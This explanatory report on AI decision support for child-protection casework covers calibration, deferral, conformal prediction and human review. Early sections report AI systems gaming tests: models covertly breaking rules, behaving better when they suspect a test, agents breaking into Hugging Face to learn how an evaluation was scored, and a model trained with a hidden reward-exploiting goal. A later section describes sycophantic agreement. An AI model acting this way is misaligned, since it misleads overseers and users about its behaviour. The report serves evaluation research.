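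Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. For the model o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, and the 0.4% rate alone doesn't show how much.

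Agents that know they are being tested may also try to interfere with the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The case shows that a score can be unreliable because the system was trying to influence it. It doesn't show how well models spot a disguised test, since an agent could hardly mistake a hacking exercise for everyday work.

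How much this matters to the caseworker depends on her software. Epic's sepsis model turns a patient's measurements into a score, and there is little reason to think it has learned to distinguish a study from routine care. An AI agent that reads the nurse's report, searches the county's records and writes a recommendation is much more like the models in these experiments. Such an agent could recognize a test from invented files, for instance if every family had a tidy history and exactly one problem. The office's trial on live reports would avoid this problem because the cases are real.

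### What access to the inside adds to an audit

Outside auditors can usually only give a system inputs and look at its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should also be able to examine a model's weights, internal calculations, training data, code and documentation.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that auditors can find more when they have access to a model's weights and training data. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the models that graded it in training, even by exploiting their flaws. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth,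 which could only send the model messages, did not. With only four teams, the experiment can't show how large this advantage is in general. The teams also knew there was something to find, which real auditors often don't.

Internal access can also help evaluate models that recognise tests. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns inside the model that corresponded to the idea that a situation was fake or a test, suppressed some of them, and ran the tests again. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, which suggested that its good behaviour had depended partly on suspecting a test. Nobody could do this with inputs and outputs alone. But suppressing a pattern can have side effects, so the new rate of misbehaviour may also differ from the rate in real use.

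Auditors still need to count a model's mistakes even when they can inspect its weights. If an auditor searches the weights and finds nothing wrong, there is no equivalent of the rule of three to apply, because nobody knows what share of the possible problems the search would have revealed. For systems like the caseworker's, the training data and documentation may be more useful than the weights. People made the decisions to use billing codes in Epic's model and to treat cost as a stand-in for need before any training began. An office can ask a vendor in writing what it trained the software to predict and where the answers used in training came from. A manager with no technical background could see the problem if the vendor replied that the software predicts cost.

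## Whether stated confidence helps people decide when to rely

The office's tests give the caseworker one accuracy figure for a large group of files. Many systems also attach a confidence figure to each output, so her screen might show "close, 90%". If that figure is reliable, she can spend her time on the files where the software is most likely to be wrong.

### What the figure should mean

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose the software used three levels of confidence in the office's test of 1,000 files:

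| Stated confidence | Files | Right recommendations | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 90% | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

This is perfect calibration. But a program that made the same recommendations and gave every one a confidence of 90% would also be perfectly calibrated, because 900 of the 1,000 were right, and its figure would not help anyone choose which files to check.

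AUROC, the measure used in the sepsis studies, can also show how well stated confidence separates right recommendations from wrong ones. With ties counted as half, it is about 0.79 for the software in the table and 0.5 for the program that always shows 90%. Conversely, a program could have a perfect AUROC of 1 and still be badly calibrated, for example if it showed 60% for every right recommendation and 55% for every wrong one.

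The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups outputs into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

error = sum over bands of (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |average confidence − share right|

If the software attached 98% to all 1,000 files, the error would be 0.08.

A system can be well calibrated on one task and worse on another. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev, an AI model for tasks such as classifying text. Its calibration error was 0.019 when it judged film reviews and 0.077 when it sorted news stories by topic. Within one office, a system's calibration can likewise differ between school reports and anonymous phone calls.

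### How sure to be before closing a file

Let *p* be the chance that a child needs a visit, *F* the harm of a false alarm (a needless visit) and *M* the harm of a miss (a wrong closure). If the caseworker visits, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If she closes the file, it is p × M. She should visit when closing would do more harm:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a wrong closure is ten times as bad as a needless visit, she should visit whenever the chance that closing is wrong is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. When the tool recommends closing with a calibrated confidence of 90%, that chance is 10%, so she should still visit.

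Suppose the screen shows "close, 95%" for the hungry seven-year-old. If the figure is calibrated, 5 in every 100 children with files like this need a visit. Closing all 100 files would do as much harm as 50 needless visits, while visiting all 100 families would mean 95 needless visits, so she should close the file. But if the software is overconfident and only 85% of these closures are right, closing all 100 would do as much harm as 150 needless visits, while visiting all 100 families would mean only 85. In that case she should visit, but if she trusts the 95% she will close the file.

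Other errors of the same size would do no damage. If the software gave a child a 60% chance of needing a visit when the true figure was 50%, she would visit either way. An office should therefore check calibration most carefully near its threshold, because an average over all files can hide errors there. When a child's figure is close to the threshold, it may also be worth finding out more before deciding, for example by ringing the nurse.

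### What people do with the figure

In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each worker made 40 predictions, first alone and then with the option of using an AI's prediction instead. Half saw the AI's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

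When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the confidence figure chose its prediction more often than those who didn't. People who saw no figure relied on the AI about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. (Bar charts of each fact's contribution had no clear effect of this kind, but only nine people saw them.) However, the final predictions were no more accurate with the confidence figure than without it.

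On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Low confidence warned them that the AI might be wrong, but the AI was still more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a related limit, that users can't tell a right output from a wrong one when both have the same stated confidence. To judge a case better than the confidence figure allows, the caseworker needs information of her own, such as news of the grandmother.

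In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence fitted its answer on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

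When the AI stated high confidence in its right answers and low confidence in its wrong ones, its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When this was reversed, the gain was only 2 points. Reversed confidence made people more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but it had a larger effect on people who started out wrong. They mostly refused right advice that came with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues use a score on which 1 means that people are as likely to keep a wrong answer as to accept right advice, and higher values mean that they are more likely to keep it. The score was 0.54 when confidence matched the answers and 6.29 when it was reversed.

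Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, to describe the fitting cases. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense is sometimes right when its confidence is low, and no vendor could make confidence fit every answer without already knowing which answers were wrong. The 20 points are closer to what people might gain from a system that could perfectly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The two kinds of case also used different puzzles, which may explain some of the difference.

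### Passing uncertain files to a person

An office could build the figure into a rule, so that the caseworker doesn't have to interpret it on every file. Under *deferral*, the software settles the cases in which its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the rest to a person. Whether this helps depends on how well the person does on the cases she receives. Here are two ways the caseworker could have got her 850 files right in the office's test:

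| Stated confidence | Software right | Caseworker right, version 1 | Caseworker right, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (500 files) | 490 | 450 | 460 |
| 90% (300 files) | 270 | 250 | 260 |
| 70% (200 files) | 140 | 150 | 130 |

If the software hands the 200 files marked 70% to the caseworker, the office gets 910 files right in version 1, which is better than the software alone, and 890 in version 2, which is worse. The caseworker's overall accuracy is the same in both versions. The census workers were like the caseworker in version 2, because the files that were hard for the AI were hard for them too.

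Systems can also defer to other systems. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 as judges of other models' answers. Both scored 92.5% on ordinary comparisons, but Jev fell behind when it was hard to tell which answer was correct. This suits deferral because the stronger model is better on the cases Jev would hand over. *Jev in the Wild* (2026) reports that sending uncertain cases to stronger models can improve the balance between accuracy and cost.

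The cut-off should also reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. An office that thinks a wrong closure is ten times as bad as a needless visit might let the software arrange visits at 70% confidence but have it refer every closure below 91% to a person.

### Showing a set of answers

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single recommendation with a set of options that contains the right one at a rate the office chooses. Suppose the software divides 100% among four options: close the file, ring the school, visit this week, or visit today. To get sets that contain the right option 90% of the time, the office would:

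1. Take 99 files with known right answers that the vendor didn't use to train the software.
2. Record the percentage that the software gave to the right option on each file, and list these percentages from highest to lowest.
3. Find the 90th percentage on the list. Say it is 15%.
4. On each new file, show every option to which the software gives at least 15%.

For the seven-year-old, the software might give 55% to closing the case, 25% to ringing the school, 17% to visiting this week and 3% to visiting today. The caseworker would see the first three options, a sign that the software hasn't narrowed the choice much. On an easier file, with 92% for closing, she would see only that option.

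If α is the share of misses the office will accept, here 10%, the guarantee is

chance that the set contains the right option ≥ 1 − α

To prove this, suppose we rank the new file with the 99 old ones, from highest to lowest, by the percentage given to the right option. If the new file is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and in that case its right option is in the set. The percentages don't have to be calibrated for this to work, but poor percentages make the sets bigger.

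The proof requires the files to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the 100 is as likely as any other. This holds if they are all random draws from the same stream of reports. It can fail under distribution shift, for example if schools start using a new form.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all files. If 80% of reports come from schools and 20% from anonymous callers, the sets could contain the right option for 95% of the school reports and only 70% of the calls. The 90% also isn't guaranteed for the files where the set has only one option, which are the ones an office would most like to automate. If 60 of 100 files get a single option and all ten misses are among them, the single options would be right only 83% of the time.

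An office can run the procedure separately for each kind of family if it has enough old files for each. With *n* old files, the cut-off is at place (n + 1) × (1 − α) on the list, rounded up. For a 90% guarantee (α = 0.1), the six school reports on newly arrived families are too few, because the cut-off would be at seventh place. The office could guarantee 90% only by showing all four options every time. However narrow the group, the guarantee applies to the group as a whole and not to any one child.

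### How sure a language model sounds

A language model usually answers in sentences, and readers judge its confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those judgments with probabilities taken from the model itself. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

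In the first part of the study, 122 people each read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal figures had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The internal figures therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

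Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may be partly responsible, because Steyvers and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers from each level of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. A reader used to more accurate answers would guess too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

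In the second part, another 179 people read explanations of varying length that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People sensibly had more confidence when the wording was surer. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell which answers were right. A caseworker might trust three paragraphs about a family more than one line, even if the longer text had no better evidence behind it.

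Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

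The models in the study are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the gap between a model's internal information and its stated confidence remains. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal numbers contained well-calibrated information about accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect. Adjusting those numbers while the models ran made the stated confidence better calibrated.

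Expressing uncertainty can improve decisions in some settings. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer medical questions with a model's help. When the model's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the model less and got more questions right.

Visual cues did less well in a similar task. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty and the others each saw one kind of display:

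| Display | Agreed with the model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One bar for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A diagram with a figure for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | 73% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the higher agreement with highlighted words was statistically significant. People may have assumed the unmarked words were safe. The highlights were based on each word's probability, which can be low when there are several good ways to phrase something and high when the model repeats a common mistake. The diagram was meant to encourage caution, but it replaced some of people's checking. Those who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who were shown no uncertainty.

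Such displays may still work, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which are often overconfident, and the questions were hard to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people notice errors in a language model's search results and make more accurate decisions. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways to reduce over-reliance on language models, including highlighting uncertainty, and found that they generally made people reject good advice as well as bad. An office should therefore try a display on its own staff and files, and count how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

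### When the model agrees with the user

The caseworker may also take agreement as a sign of confidence. She writes, "I think we can close this one. Do you agree?" and the model replies that closing seems reasonable. This agreement should reassure her only if the model might have disagreed. Language models tend to agree with users, a fault called *sycophancy*. Developers train many of them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can reward agreement. In the experiments with hints, a professor's opinion or a user's "Are you sure?" sometimes changed a model's answer.

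The office's test shows how much this can weaken agreement as a sign that a decision is right. The software had no access to the caseworker's first decisions, and when the two matched, they were right on 780 of 810 files, or 96%. Suppose a language model started with the same recommendations but was then shown her decisions, and switched to hers in half of the disagreements where she was right and half of those where she was wrong. They would now agree on 905 files and be right on 815 of them, or 90%. If the model always switched, they would agree on all 1,000 files and be right on 850, the same 85% she got right on her own, so its agreement would give her no new information, however confident it sounded.

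She can avoid part of the problem by asking "close or visit?" before she gives an opinion. The office could also remove colleagues' opinions from the model's copy of the file, but the notes containing those opinions might also contain the only first-hand news about the family.

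## Whether human review improves the result

Experiments have often found that a person and software together make more mistakes than the software would alone, even though an office that has its caseworker review every recommendation expects the review to reduce mistakes.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help performed. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

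Both results can be true because it takes no skill to gain from a more accurate adviser. In one of the experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Someone who copied the AI on a random share *k* of the reviews would expect to be right on

55% + k × (73% − 55%)

This reaches 69% when *k* is about 78%, so participants could have got their whole improvement by copying the AI on roughly four in five reviews, no matter which ones. They would have done better by copying it on every review.

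A person working with an AI can do better than either alone only if the person knows when to follow the AI's advice. The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, where people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%. Together they were right 90% of the time, more than choosing at random between their answers could have achieved.

The pooled results show the same split. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. Also, when there are only two options, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI is wrong in most disagreements with it. Part of the average loss may come from comparing the combination with the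 higher of two measured scores, which tends to be inflated by chance. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

Most of these experiments used older AI systems that sorted cases into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (any gap from 0.18 to 0.52 fits the data).

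The larger loss doesn't prove that combinations are getting worse, because the two analyses cover different kinds of AI and mix measures of accuracy, speed and quality. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, errors by the AI agents would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern in a different set of studies.

### What professionals do with the advice

Many participants in these experiments were online workers with little experience of the task. Professionals might do better, since they often have information the system lacks.

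In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The AI had only the X-ray. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five specialists.

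The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%. The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's when they saw them, so they hadn't ignored it. Seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

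Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, which an example can show. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. The AI gives an output that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the AI detected something she missed, she should triple the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If it detected only the shadow she already saw, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%.

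The model that best fits the radiologists' answers has them treating the AI's output as new evidence every time, but giving it too little weight:

new odds = old odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ

Someone who gave new evidence its full weight would have *b* = 1. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study put *b* at 0.26 for the radiologists. With that weight, the radiologist in the example moves to 25% whether or not the AI has found something new. She responds too little when it has and too much when it hasn't. Telling her to trust the AI more would fix the first mistake and make the second one worse.

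Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model that is better than they are. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors who didn't have it. The written cases suited the model, since somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. But the doctors with the model had the same text and still scored far below the model alone.

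Whether professionals accept too much advice or too little varies from task to task. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, compared seven sets of decisions by clinicians who gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then gave a final one. Six of the sets come from the studies of 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions in *Under what influence*, most of which used a simulated AI. Their counts give the two ratios from the office's test, *a* (right advice accepted after a wrong first answer) and *s* (wrong advice rejected after a right one):

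| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | a | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy: colitis severity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
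| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Clinicians using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and clinicians alone only in the last three rows, where clinicians alone were at least slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. The counts in those four rows suggest a different problem, because clinicians resisted wrong advice at least 85% of the time but also rejected most of the right advice that would have corrected their own mistakes. On the knee scans, they overrode the AI in 440 disagreements and were right in only 202, so overriding it less often would have brought their accuracy closer to the AI's.

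The spinal X-rays gave the largest gain but the least evidence, because only seven orthopaedists took part.

Professionals who decide better than the tool don't always gain from it either. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a published nine-factor risk score, before deciding on bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Imai and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the score didn't significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made. The judges may therefore have been right to give the score little weight. Courts can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so these comparisons need more assumptions than comparisons of diagnoses do.

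### Why reviewers miss errors

The clinicians in the table had already committed to a diagnosis when they saw the AI's. Reviewers who see the output first can do much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

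| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The gap overstates the harm from bad advice, because the left-hand figures include the benefit of good advice. Even so, the contrast with the clinicians who judged first is striking. A suggestion can anchor readers, who then look for signs that fit it and may stop once they find one.

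Training people in how AI fails may not be enough to help them catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who got flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

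The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3% for doctors given flawed suggestions and 84.9% for the others, and that only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the first group scored about 23 points lower on the flawed ones. Both groups had access to an AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without one.

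Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave people puzzles with tempting wrong answers and a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with a group without the chatbot, people in the first experiment scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to it also made them more confident, even after errors.

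At those rates, the chatbot would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time:

25r > 15(1 − r), so r > 0.375

Accepting a good system's answers without checking them can therefore raise accuracy. But a hospital or child-protection office that relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes gets no protection if that person doesn't check. The pattern persisted under time pressure, when people have more reason to accept a ready answer.

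Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer, because people who almost never find one learn to stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

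A caseworker reviewing good software is in much the same position. Suppose she checks 20 recommendations a day, at five minutes each, and one in 100 is wrong. She will meet about one mistake a week, after more than eight hours of checking. If she catches half of the mistakes, she will spend nearly 17 hours checking for each one she catches. She and her manager will both be tempted to shorten the checks, and it may be months before anyone notices a difference.

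People seem to adjust their effort in this way. In the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, members of the public who used an AI to check facts spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false. This is partly sensible, since a well-calibrated AI is usually right when its confidence is high. Showing people the AI's figures reduced their effort by about 10% overall and made their own judgments only slightly less accurate.

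*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

### Skills after months with an AI

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need to notice errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen.

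Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

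This result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which doctors got used to AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Because the study included only 19 doctors in four centres, a change in a few doctors' habits could also account for much of the fall.

Even if AI caused the drop in performance, the study can't show that the doctors had lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to forget something they had done thousands of times. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI's highlights and paid less attention without them, which might be quicker to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, test both groups without it, and test them again after a few weeks of unaided practice.

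The caseworker's office could check whether her unaided accuracy was falling by comparing the decisions she made on practice days, when the software was off, with what later happened to the families. One practice day a month would produce few files per caseworker, so the office would have to combine results from many caseworkers.

### Remedies for weak review

The mammogram results are a reason to have reviewers always judge a case before they see the output. This order seems to protect right answers, but it can also protect wrong ones. In five of the seven clinical tasks, clinicians who began with a wrong answer kept it more often than they accepted the right advice. All of these clinicians judged first, so the studies can't show how much the order contributed. In the chest X-ray experiment, 35 of the radiologists assessed every patient first without AI and then with it, and Agarwal and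 colleagues found no evidence that order affected the quality of diagnoses.

Having reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the system's advice therefore makes most sense where bad advice is the main danger. It makes less sense for a reviewer who is much less accurate than the system, because she may defend her own answer against a better one. It also takes longer, which matters when she has many files to review.

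Feedback has more support, though the evidence is tentative. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

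Berger and colleagues compared how people with AI help did against the better of the two alone, in standard deviations:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The contrast in the second row suggests that explanations might start to help once people can find out which ones go with wrong answers. But only 24 comparisons included both feedback and explanations, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback. Researchers who provided feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or designed better experiments.

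The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, but still did worse than the AI whenever the AI was confident. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, rewards and feedback improved people's accuracy but didn't eliminate surrender to the AI. Thirty puzzles or statements may be too few to learn from, but a caseworker who rarely hears what happened to a child could learn less from thousands of files.

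Planted errors could give a reviewer some of the feedback that her normal work doesn't. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. This supports giving reviewers regular practice on old files with many wrong recommendations, as well as hiding a few wrong recommendations in their real work.

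The same research found that people who expect more targets also become more willing to report one that isn't there. A caseworker who has just spent an hour catching planted mistakes might start overriding good recommendations, so the office should count both missed mistakes and wrongly overridden recommendations before and after the exercise.

Splitting the cases has the clearest experimental support. In the fact-checking experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment took place in 2024. If the model gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, someone who simply follows it will be right with probability

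max(x, 1 − x)

People did worse than this when *x* was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. When the model was evenly split, for example, they were right 62% of the time. The researchers used these results to design a deferral rule, then tested it on new participants:

| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the model's figure | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the figure | 72.3% |
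| The model decides everything | 73.3% |
| The model decides clear cases, people decide the rest without the figure | 74.7% |
| The model decides clear cases, people decide the rest with the figure | 74.9% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. Nearly all of the benefit came from giving each case to the right party rather than from showing people the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the radiologists. The best arrangement they found would give most patients either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without AI, and few to a radiologist using AI.

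Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their small average gain could be due to chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those studies may differ from the rest in other ways. The Swedish mammography trial also used AI scores to decide how much human attention each scan got, although a radiologist still read every scan.

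Splitting the files would give the caseworker more time for those on which she does better than the software. Nobody would look at the others unless the office sampled them. Splitting works only if the software's confidence is reliable, since a confidently wrong recommendation would be accepted without review.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen if the fact-checkers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Instead of running a new experiment, they assumed that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they had to the same probability from the old one.

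| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the model's figure | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the older model, human review of every answer slightly improved the estimated result. With the newer model, the same review would turn about 340 right answers in every 10,000 into wrong ones. People would still be useful on some statements, but even the best division of statements between people and the model would barely improve on leaving them all to the model. The real figures could differ, because people who learned how good the newer model was might follow it more often. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found that 12 were errors in the answer key.

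The reason is the break-even condition from the office's test: a reviewer has to correct more of the system's errors than she adds by overriding right outputs. With 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, for example, catching half of them makes up for at most 5 wrong overrides among the 990 right outputs. If she catches half of the errors, her overrides must be at least this careful:

| System's error rate | Most right outputs she can wrongly override |
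|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6%, or about 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 0.51%, or about 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000 |

Even a good reviewer could easily fail the last two tests if she is tired or slightly overconfident. A better system therefore needs a more selective reviewer, but its errors are too rare to keep her in practice.

These limits count all mistakes equally. If a wrong closure is ten times as bad as a needless visit, a caseworker who reviews only closures can wrongly override ten times as many closures before she does more harm than good. Review can also be worthwhile if she catches a few disastrous mistakes that anyone would recognise, such as a file that mixes up two families.

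A reviewer also has an advantage when she has information that the system lacks, as the radiologists did with the clinical histories. In the office's test of 1,000 files, a caseworker was less accurate than the software overall, but she would have raised its score from 900 to 920 by overriding it only when she had first-hand news about the family.

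## Where decision support becomes decision-making

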